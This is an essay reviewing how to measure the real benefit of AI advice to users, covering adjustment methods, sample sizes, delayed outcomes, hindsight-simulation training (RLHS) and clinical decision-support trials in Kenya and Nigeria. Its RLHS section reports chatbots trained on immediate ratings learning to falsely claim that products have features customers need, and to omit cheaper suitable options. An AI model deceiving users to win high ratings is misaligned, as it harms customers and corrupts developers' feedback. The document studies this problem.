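Without randomisation, a researcher can match each follower with a non-follower who has similar recorded traits, or use a statistical model to adjust for the differences. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested how well this works using 663 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook. They set the control groups aside and tried to recover the experimental results by comparing people who saw an advert with people who didn't, adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each user. In the median experiment, adverts raised the rate of outcomes such as purchases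 by 5%. The median estimate was 64% with matching and 24% with a newer machine-learning method.

Facebook chooses who sees an advert partly by predicting who will respond, so selection may be unusually strong there. But few AI developers will know 5,000 relevant facts about a user, and the facts that most affect whether someone follows health advice, such as motivation, are rarely recorded.

Adjustment can work better than this. Murray and Hernán adjusted for 39 characteristics that the heart trial had recorded at the start, and for changes at later visits, and the gap in deaths between reliable and unreliable placebo-takers largely disappeared. Their estimates of the remaining gap ran from −0.7 to 4.5 percentage points, with margins of error of around 10 points. But they had the advantage of knowing that the right answer was about zero. An AI developer could run a similar check using advice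 that cannot affect the outcome. If, after adjustment, users who follow the assistant's film recommendations still recover faster from back pain than users who don't, the adjustment hasn't removed the differences between the two groups.

### Long conversations, other advice and other users

Most conversations with an assistant run over several turns, and what users ask next depends on what they have just read. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which this makes the better model look worse. An old and a new model both produce usable drafts for 90% of routine emails, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult emails and the old one on 30%. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages people to bring it something difficult next. Over two requests, the old model succeeds about 87% of the time and the new one 81%.

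For every 100 users, the new model wrote 56 usable difficult emails in the second round, and the old model wrote 3. A developer who counts successes per request will miss this difference, so it is better to assign each user to one model at random and measure what each user gets out of the product. Li also shows, in a simple model, that if users and the AI react strongly enough to each other, small early differences grow and longer conversations make the comparison less precise.

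A long conversation usually has only one outcome. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026), which describes a way for AI agents to learn from experience, handles a similar problem by not counting a final success as separate evidence for every step that led to it. Likewise, a user's recovery after a twenty-message conversation is one piece of evidence, and we can't tell which messages helped. Randomising one message would reveal its effect, but that effect would include everything the message changed in the rest of the conversation.

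People also get advice from elsewhere. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), 25% of the control group said they had used some other AI tool for the task, mostly ChatGPT. The trial therefore can't show how much AI advice helps compared with no AI advice. If the other tools helped as much as Security Copilot, the measured effect would be a quarter too small. It would still be a fair estimate of what Security Copilot adds when people can already use ChatGPT, which is what the researchers wanted to measure.

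Spillovers between users also distort the comparison. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a platform whose recommender learns from all users' behaviour together. When an experiment changes what the treated users watch, the recommender may start showing similar videos to the control users, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Spillovers can also occur when the same professional handles both treated and control cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows how this happens when a judge's response to an algorithm's predictions depends on which earlier cases included a prediction.

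Spillovers can also exaggerate a benefit. If better CV advice gets one applicant a job that another applicant would otherwise have had, a trial will record a gain even though no more people are in work.

The usual remedy is to randomise groups that don't affect each other much, such as whole clinics or towns. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to how effects spread. Randomising groups makes the estimate less precise, because people in the same place tend to have similar outcomes. With 20 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes in the same clinic, a trial needs nearly twice as many patients as one that randomises patients individually.

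### How many people a test needs

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, a standard rule gives the number of people needed in each arm:

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here $p$ is the usual rate of the outcome and $d$ is the difference the researcher wants to detect. The factor of 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% significance level. Detecting a 2-percentage-point change from 50% takes $16 \times 0.25 / 0.02^2$, or 10,000 people per arm. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for novel causal claims, which raises the number to about 17,000.

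Because $d$ is squared, diluting an effect sharply increases the number of people a trial needs. If researchers could randomise the bedtime routine itself, they could detect its 15-point effect with about 180 people per arm. Randomising the answers changes the behaviour of only one person in five, so the difference shrinks to 3 points and the trial needs 25 times as many people, about 4,400 per arm. Rare outcomes also require large trials. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.8% takes nearly 40,000 people per arm. The difficulty with rare outcomes also arises in a Kenyan trial of AI in health care.

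Noise also weakens the correlation between label and outcome across users, as it does across experiments. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences rather than chance. If $\rho$ is the true correlation between label and outcome, and $R_S$ and $R_Y$ are their reliabilities, the correlation that researchers observe will be about

$$r = \rho\sqrt{R_S R_Y}$$

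With a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.6 for the label and 0.3 for the outcome, the observed correlation is $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.18}$, or about 0.21. A researcher might conclude that the label was nearly useless. Even a perfectly reliable label would raise the observed correlation only to 0.27, because most of the noise is in the outcome. This tends to happen when one person's recovery depends heavily on luck.

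The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same user rates the answer and later reports the outcome, a cheerful temperament may raise both, which can make the observed correlation higher than the true one. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, has a similar effect when users rate the answer after they know the result.

### Outcomes that arrive late

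Someone who hasn't recovered after ten days may recover on day forty. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because the researcher knows that the outcome hasn't happened yet but not whether it will. Counting everyone who hasn't recovered yet as a failure makes advice look worse than it is, and the error is largest for advice that works slowly. Suppose a quick remedy eventually helps 50% of people, after 15 days on average, and an exercise programme helps 60%, after 60 days on average. If the delays follow the exponential pattern described below, then after 30 days the remedy will have helped 43% and the programme only 24%, so researchers who stopped the study then would wrongly conclude that the remedy helps more people.

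Online advertisers met the problem of delayed outcomes early, because people often buy something days after clicking on an advert. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) reports that in one dataset from the advertising company Criteo, half of the purchases and other "conversions" came more than a day after the click, and 13% came after more than two weeks. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) points out that waiting for complete data leaves the advertiser with an out-of-date model. AI developers must also choose between waiting and using incomplete data, and if they wait, they may have replaced the model by the time the outcomes are in.

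Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) proposed fitting two models together, one for whether a conversion will ever happen and one for how long it takes. Let $p$ be the chance that it ever happens, and suppose the delay follows an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda$. If nothing has happened by time $t$, the chance that it still will is

$$\frac{p\,e^{-\lambda t}}{1 - p + p\,e^{-\lambda t}}$$

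Suppose a treatment eventually works for half of patients, after 30 days on average. A patient who hasn't recovered after 10 days still has a 42% chance of recovering, so it would be wrong to count the treatment as a failure. After 90 days without recovery, the chance is 5%, and counting it as a failure is reasonable.

Real delays don't follow a neat exponential curve. Yasui and colleagues found that conversions rise and fall over each 24 hours, and they proposed reweighting the data instead. If only 40% of eventual conversions would have appeared by now, each observed conversion counts as 2.5. Both methods require researchers to have followed some people long enough to see late outcomes. Without those people, researchers can't easily tell a treatment that helps a few people quickly from one that helps many slowly.

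Pain and income also don't fit a yes-or-no model. *DMRL* (2026), another advertising paper, predicts continuous long-term rewards from people's early responses, using patterns from earlier experiments. This makes the early responses surrogates, with all the assumptions that surrogates need. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* points out that if a language model simulates the early responses, the developer needs a second set of assumptions.

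Recent work on language models has studied delayed consequences mainly in simulations, where researchers can replay events. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), AI agents ran the buying desk of a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days. Customers who received too little food reduced their orders weeks later. Across 323 runs with such customers, the agents connected falling orders with their own earlier shortfalls in 21% of runs, and they protected all their customers within three days of noting the connection in only 4%.

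Researchers can settle what a decision caused by restarting the simulator from the same morning with a different decision. They can't restart a real person's day. Bansal and colleagues also used these saved mornings to train a smaller model. After training, it less often abandoned its commitments to protect customers, and the share of runs with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so that gain is not established.

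Learning from users' immediate reactions avoids the delay but can fail badly. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small model learned from simulated users, some of whom thanked it warmly but left without what they needed. In three of five runs, the model mistakenly counted a few of these conversations as successes on the first night, and its test scores fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the average of 62 when the model learned from the true outcomes.

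### Following up a random sample

The small follow-up sample that tests whether a label still predicts outcomes can also correct the labels of everyone else, if the developer chooses it at random. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for one such method, prediction-powered inference. If $f$ is the outcome that the label predicts and $Y$ is the real one, the estimated average outcome is

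$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(Y_j - f_j)$$

where $N$ is the number of users with labels and $m$ is the number followed up. Suppose the labels predict that 60% of 100,000 users will do well. The developer follows 1,000 at random. The labels predicted 61% for this group, but only 53% did well, so the predictions were 8 points too high and the corrected estimate for everyone is 52%.

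Calibration can save a lot of money when the label tracks the outcome closely. Landesberg and Narayan tested it using a stronger AI model's ratings as the outcome. Collecting those ratings for 5% of the answers was enough to rank 99% of pairs of systems correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost. Without calibration, the confidence intervals around the cheap scores missed the true value in all 50 trials.

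Real outcomes are much harder to predict. Calibration can remove a consistent error, but it can't add information that the label never had, as *Who Drifted* (2026) shows for cheap AI judges. If the label and the outcome correlate at only 0.21, the label accounts for less than 5% of the variation in outcomes, so using it reduces the number of people to follow by less than 5%. The trial that needed 10,000 people per arm would still need more than 9,500. A developer can estimate roughly how far the labels are off by following relatively few people, but telling two similar versions apart by their effects on people's lives still takes thousands.

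All of this requires a random sample, which a follow-up survey doesn't provide because some users are more likely to reply than others. Suppose that 52% of users did well and that they are twice as likely to reply as the rest. Then about 68% of the replies will report success. If the success rate predicted from the labels was 60%, the developer will conclude that it was too low, even though it was 8 percentage points above the true rate.

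Feedback inside products can be even more selective. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on the "love" reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot gave to about 0.1% of its messages. Messages without a reaction were treated as negative examples, though many of them must have been good answers. Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected email-triggered follow-up ratings, which over-represent matters that continue by email.

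Dropout brings the same bias into randomised trials, especially if one version loses more of its disappointed users than the other. Researchers can give more weight to remaining users who resemble those who left, as Murray and Hernán did for missed clinic visits. This works only if the records capture why people left. Without that assumption, if 20% of an arm disappears and half of the rest did well, the whole arm's true success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a range far too wide to detect a 3-point difference.

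It is therefore usually better to pick a small random sample and try hard to reach everyone in it than to email every user and accept whatever comes back. Developers can also choose outcomes that don't need a reply, such as Alibaba's record of repeat contacts. If some people still don't answer, the researchers can phone or visit a random few of them and count each person they reach as representing several who didn't answer.

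## Simulation experiments in which the user's true benefit is known

A simulation avoids the delay and noise of following real users because the researcher can calculate the benefit of every choice. The main experiment of this kind is Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), which Liang and colleagues first posted in January 2025. They trained some chatbots on immediate ratings and others on hindsight-simulated labels, then compared how well users did with each.

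### Foresight value and hindsight value

An immediate rating reflects the utility that the user expects when the conversation ends, which Liang and colleagues call the foresight value. Hindsight value is the utility expected by a world model, which here is a language model that predicts how the user's decision will turn out. In symbols,

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[EU(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}[EU(s,z)]$$

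where $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ is a possible state of the world, and $EU(s,z)$ is the average utility if the world is in state $s$ and the user acts on $z$. The user's beliefs $b$ depend on $z$, and so on what the chatbot wrote. The world model's beliefs $P_W$ need not, because the developer can leave the conversation out of its prompt.

Suppose a customer will accept only a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, buying a suitable set 1, and buying an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot is honest, the customer expects a utility of 0. If it falsely claims that one set has 8K, and the customer is 90% sure this is true, the customer expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so an immediate rating favours the lie. The world model's estimate does not use the chatbot's claim. If the world model assigns a 20% chance that the set has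 8K, the purchase has an estimated utility of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the honest answer gets the better label. A more persuasive lie would raise the foresight value but leave the world model's estimate at −0.6, so it would not improve the chatbot's label.

The world model can be inaccurate, but only up to a point. If it gave the set a 60% chance of having 8K, it would value the purchase at 0.2, and training would favor the false claim even though the chatbot had not caused the error. A world model that included the common misconception that rest helps a bad back would likewise reward advice to rest. The evaluator sees the conversation as well as the outcome, so it might still score a charming chatbot slightly higher.

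Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the evaluator must look. If each step's reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, then $N$ steps of hindsight give the difference in utility between two chatbots to within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference is 10, and the error is at most 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. This bound covers only the error from stopping early. It assumes the steps unfold as they would in reality, so it gives no guarantee when the world model is wrong.

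### Shopping, restaurants and courses

The main task is an online shop with ten kinds of product. Each scenario offers three items, each with a price and eight features listed in the shop's information as present, absent or unspecified. The customer has one absolute requirement and sometimes also wants the lowest price. Only the chatbot has access to the feature information, so the customer has to ask. The restaurant and course tasks work the same way, with features such as fresh pasta or vegan options for restaurants and mentoring or a certificate for courses.

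The user's utility is

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the user chooses nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the choice fails the requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest suitable price}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if the choice meets it} \end{cases}$$

In one scenario, the customer needed an 8K television. Television A had 8K and cost \$1,860, C had 8K and cost \$1,438, and B cost \$1,010 but its resolution was unspecified. Buying C scored 1 and buying A scored 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

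A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, and the chatbots were two smaller models from Meta's Llama family. The simulated customer talked to chatbots from two shops, decided what to buy, and said which shop had served it better. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons to train each chatbot on each task.

For the immediate labels, the customer compared the shops based only on the conversations. With partial hindsight, it received limited information about the outcome before comparing them, such as whether the item it had bought met the requirement. With oracle hindsight, it received the full information, which a real customer would rarely have.

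### How satisfaction and utility came apart

As training on immediate feedback continued, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their utility fell. The first version of the paper reports these results for Llama-2-7B in the simulated shop, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO and DPO are both training methods, but only PPO uses a reward model.

| Method | Labels | Satisfaction | Utility |
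|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their one requirement. Customers would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. Yet their satisfaction was equivalent to 4.9 out of 5. The instructions told the simulated customer to rate accurate information high and misleading information low, but the customer could not check which it was getting.

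Utility with hindsight labels was positive but well below 1. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, since in some scenarios no item met the requirement. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-3-8B and in the restaurant and course tasks. When they used Llama-2-7B as its own world model, it predicted outcomes less accurately, but utility after PPO training was 0.12, not much worse than the 0.18 reached with the much larger world model. A mediocre world model was therefore good enough here, although it mostly had to predict whether a product had a feature.

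*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, examined how training on immediate feedback changed what the chatbot claimed about the cheapest item in each scenario. When the chatbot had not been told whether the item had the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the item did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When it had been told that the feature was absent, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers on a multiple-choice question. They concluded that training had weakened the link between the facts and the model's claims more than it had confused the model about the facts.

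Replies that misled the customer with literally true statements were also associated with a larger loss in utility after training (0.89) than before it (0.49), other things equal. The loss associated with unverified claims barely changed. This matters for hindsight labels because a customer who learns how a purchase turned out will discover a false claim about that item, but may not discover what the chatbot left out about the other items.

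The RLHS paper gives an example of this failure. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, preferably the cheapest. Both A, at \$950, and B, at \$770, had them. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only A did, so the customer bought A and scored 0.81 instead of 1. Partial hindsight would not have revealed the error, because A did have adjustable racks. Oracle hindsight can reveal such omissions, which may be why it gave slightly higher utility. But real users seldom learn how the options they rejected would have turned out.

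Some of the dishonesty carried over to tasks other than shopping. Liang and colleagues tested the Llama-3-8B models trained on shopping on HaluEval, a set of questions about whether a text contains made-up information. Accuracy on the question-answering part fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback and was 58% after hindsight training. On a test of whether the model would withhold private email addresses, refusals fell from 62% to 58% with immediate feedback and rose to 71% with hindsight. These changes are modest, but both methods had trained the model only on shopping.

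### The 200-person study

To see whether the result held for people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform. In each of ten shopping scenarios, they randomly assigned ten people to a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten to one trained with partial hindsight.

Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about the feature or the price before buying or leaving. They chose their questions from a menu, and the researchers had generated the replies in advance. After deciding, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers calculated the regret rate from these choices.

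| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The difference of 0.05 in immediate ratings could easily be due to chance. A developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot, although one left people 0.59 points better off. The first version of the paper also reports that false statements fell from 80% to zero across the ten scenarios.

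The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 is less informative than it looks, because participants gave the second rating just after learning whether the item met their requirement. That fact also largely determines the utility score, so the second rating was bound to follow utility fairly closely. The more important result is that training on labels from a simulated customer changed what real people bought.

The study also includes a small test of whether immediate ratings are valid. People who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have higher utility if they used the hindsight-trained chatbot ($p = 0.0005$), but there was no detectable relationship among people who used the other chatbot ($p = 0.47$). With 100 people in each group, these figures imply correlations of about 0.34 and 0.07. The difference between the correlations is only borderline significant, but it is what one would expect if ratings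 stop being informative once a chatbot has been trained to get high ones.

The evidence is weaker than the 200 participants suggest. Everyone who asked the same question in the same scenario saw the same reply, so the study tested each chatbot on only ten sets of replies. The reported $p$-value for utility, $4 \times 10^{-8}$, is about what you get by treating all 200 people as independent. The hindsight-trained chatbot did better in most of the scenarios, so the direction of the effect is probably right, but its size could be quite different with other products.

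### Invented outcomes and simulated customers

Participants in the study shopped for a requirement the researchers had given them, and none of them owned the television. The task took about five minutes and paid \$1.10. Someone who needs a laptop for work might question a chatbot's claim more carefully than these participants did, or be more eager to believe it.

A language model produced the training labels in every condition, including the one Liang and colleagues call reinforcement learning from human feedback. To check the simulated customer, they had 30 people compare the two shops in each of ten training scenarios. The model agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%, and a majority vote counts a 16–14 split the same as a unanimous one.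 The participants also seem to have judged the shops without learning any outcomes, so the check is better evidence for the immediate labels than for the hindsight-simulated ones.

The simulated customer also gave higher ratings than real people did. It rated the Llama-2-7B chatbot trained by DPO on immediate feedback the equivalent of 4.9 out of 5, while people rated a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained the same way 3.74. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the simulation may overstate how much a false claim raises satisfaction.

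A more serious limitation is that the true outcome is known in every scenario. The researchers wrote the table that lists whether a television has 8K resolution, and the first version of the paper describes giving the evaluator "ground truth information about the outcome". For most advice, nobody can look up the outcome in advance. To label the two answers about back pain, a world model would have to predict how one man's back will respond to weeks of exercise he may not do, which even his physiotherapist cannot predict reliably. The experiments are good evidence that labels improve when raters learn the true outcome, but much weaker evidence that an imagined outcome helps when the truth is hard to predict. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture situations that unfold over many stages.

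The definition of benefit is narrow too. A customer who gets 8K at the lowest price scores 1 even if the set is too big for the room. Every unsuitable purchase scores −1, whether it cost \$1,000 or \$1,900 and whether or not the customer can return it for free. Liang and colleagues suggest tailoring simulated outcomes to each user's preferences and tolerance for risk, but then the developer would need to know those preferences.

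Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B (2023) and Llama-3-8B (2024), which were small models even then and are now old. A stronger model might lie less, or it might mislead people in ways that are harder to notice. The incentive to raise false hopes doesn't depend on model size, but these experiments can't show how strongly it would affect a current model.

### Later work on hindsight

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends simulated consequences from a single user to society. Given a question and a chatbot's answer, a language model generates chains of events that might follow, with a likelihood, timescale and severity for each. It then identifies groups of people the events would affect and writes feedback from their point of view. The chatbot uses this feedback to revise its answer, and the researchers train it to produce the revised answers directly. On three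 safety benchmarks, the revised answers usually beat those from other methods. For the small open model Vicuna, the narrowest win was over a method that generates several answers and keeps the best. The simulation method won 52% of those comparisons and lost 31%.

The model that predicts events in this system takes the chatbot's answer as input, unlike the world model in RLHS. An answer that describes its consequences optimistically could therefore influence the simulation used to judge it. This may do little harm when the chatbot only learns from revised answers, but it would be a problem if a developer trained the chatbot to maximise the simulated result. The benchmarks also measure whether answers seem safe and do not record what happened to people who followed them.

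Other researchers have improved the simulated user. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to write messages that an AI judge could not tell apart from a real user's, given that user's history. A better simulated customer would make the conversation and perhaps the decision more realistic, but not the predicted outcome more accurate.

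*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) instead trains a model on what real users write next. A user might reply within minutes that a suggested command produced an error, which is a real consequence. But most consequences for health or money come long after the conversation ends, and a pleased reply may reflect the same false hopes as a high immediate rating.

Much of the recent work on AI agents uses "hindsight" in a different sense. *RELACE* (2026) takes an action an agent has already taken and measures how much more or less likely the model would have been to choose it if it had been given the task's outcome. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) gives a "teacher" copy of the model the observed result of an action and trains the ordinary model to match the teacher's reassessment. Both methods learn from the actual results of the agent's own actions, such as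 an error message, but these results don't establish whether the user benefited, because an agent could complete its task perfectly and still leave its user no better off.

No published study appears to have compared hindsight-simulated labels with what later happened to real users. Researchers could do this with existing methods by collecting both immediate and hindsight-simulated labels in a trial that randomises answers. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, proposes part of what this would need. It recommends following up with consenting users days or weeks after a conversation, and using the results first for evaluation and then, once validated, for training.

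## Expert ratings compared with patient results in health care trials

Doctors are well placed to judge medical advice before its results are known, so informed-rater labels should do well in health care. It is also one of the few fields in which researchers have collected expert ratings and patient results in the same study. Most of the studies below tested AI tools that advise health workers rather than patients, so a worker has to accept the advice before a patient can benefit from it. The experts in these studies rated the workers' notes and plans with and without the tool.

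### Fewer rated errors at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. In early 2025 Penda gave about half of its officers AI Consult, a tool inside the electronic record system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's entries during the visit. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge it before continuing but does not have to act on it.

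*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had in effect chosen at random which officers got AI Consult. Researchers from Penda and OpenAI ran the study, and OpenAI paid for it. A panel of 108 physicians who had not heard of AI Consult read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. Two AI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rated the records under the same instructions.

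| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | Physician raters | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

The AI raters mostly found larger gains than the physicians did. They also agreed with the physicians more often than two physicians agreed with each other, which suggests they were competent. But as Korom and colleagues point out, a language model had already checked the notes in the AI group, so another language model may have rated those notes more favorably. The physicians' agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only fair, between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If their disagreements were random, they would have obscured the difference between the groups rather than created it.

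All the officers who had the tool and answered a survey said it improved the care they gave, and 94.5% of the officers' thumbs ratings were thumbs-up.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only 39% answered. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.23$). About the same share of each group had gone to a pharmacist, visited another clinic or come back to Penda unexpectedly.

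By the physicians' ratings, AI Consult prevented a treatment error in about 72 of every 1,000 visits, which implies that they found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without it. Yet only 43 of every 1,000 patients in the group without the tool said they were not better. Even a tool that cured all of them would have helped fewer than 72 patients per 1,000. Most of the errors the physicians marked therefore can't have stopped anyone from feeling better within eight days, though some, such as a missed case of high blood pressure, may matter later.

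Korom and colleagues also made one direct comparison between a rating and what patients did next, and the result was the opposite of what the ratings would predict. Among patients whom the physicians judged to have received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines. The researchers suggest that patients who expected medicine and got it felt that the clinic had met their needs, whether or not the medicine was justified. The analysis was post hoc, and seeking care elsewhere is a poor measure of health, but the result does show that an outcome can reflect the same false satisfaction that makes immediate ratings unreliable.

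### The randomised trial of the same tool

A second study followed patients much more carefully. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, again running on GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, describes it in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) as one of the first randomised trials of whether generative AI improves results for patients.

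The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a life-threatening event. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 and kept calling those who didn't pick up, so they lost track of only 90. Two family physicians, who didn't know whether the officer had used the tool, then decided whether each reported event met the definition. The outcome is therefore also partly an expert judgment, but it draws on what happened to the patient.

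A panel of six family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. Chance is very unlikely to explain any of these differences.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). But after adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

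In same-day interviews with 826 patients, the median satisfaction score was 4 out of 5 in both groups. Patients could not see the tool, and visits took about 11 minutes in both groups.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool while the adjusted odds of failure were lower. The likely reason is that the trial randomised officers, not patients, and some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585, and at Kawangware they were 329 and 24.

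Suppose that treatment fails more often at some clinics because their patients are sicker. If those clinics have more patients in the AI group, that group will have more failures even if the tool helps. Here is an invented example with two clinics and a tool that prevents a quarter of failures at each of them:

| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 48 of 1,200 (4%) | 72 of 2,400 (3%) |
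| Healthier patients | 28 of 2,800 (1%) | 12 of 1,600 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row only because most of its patients came from the clinic with sicker people. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic mostly removes the problem, because the analysis then compares patients at the same clinic. Adjusting for the officer also matters, because one officer with many patients and poor results can raise a whole group's raw rate.

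The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, and it is the one the trial's main analysis was designed to produce, but it doesn't establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This isn't strong support, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so when the average favours the tool, most of the clinic estimates will too.

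The trial was too small to reliably detect modest effects on patient outcomes. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. By a standard sample-size calculation with the trial's own allowance for clustering, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would require about 32,000 patients, more than three times as many as it enrolled. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. Two outside academics estimated that detecting a modest change in these events would require more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

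### Doctors who read the notes and doctors who saw the patients

The Penda raters judged care from written records, so they couldn't know what an officer had failed to notice or write down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that avoided this problem by having a physician examine every patient too. It recruited 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient first and wrote a plan covering diagnosis, tests and treatment. A language model, which the paper does not name, commented on the plan, and the worker could then revise it. Next, a physician saw the same patient, made an independent plan and provided the actual treatment. The physician then rated the worker's initial and final plans without being told which was which.

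For ethical reasons, nobody carried out the health workers' plans. The study can therefore show whether the advice led to a plan that seemed better or fitted the patient's condition better, but not whether the patient would have recovered faster.

After seeing the model's advice, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. They said after 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little improvement. They found something wrong with 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered that share by about one percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but the number of tests that the physicians thought useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

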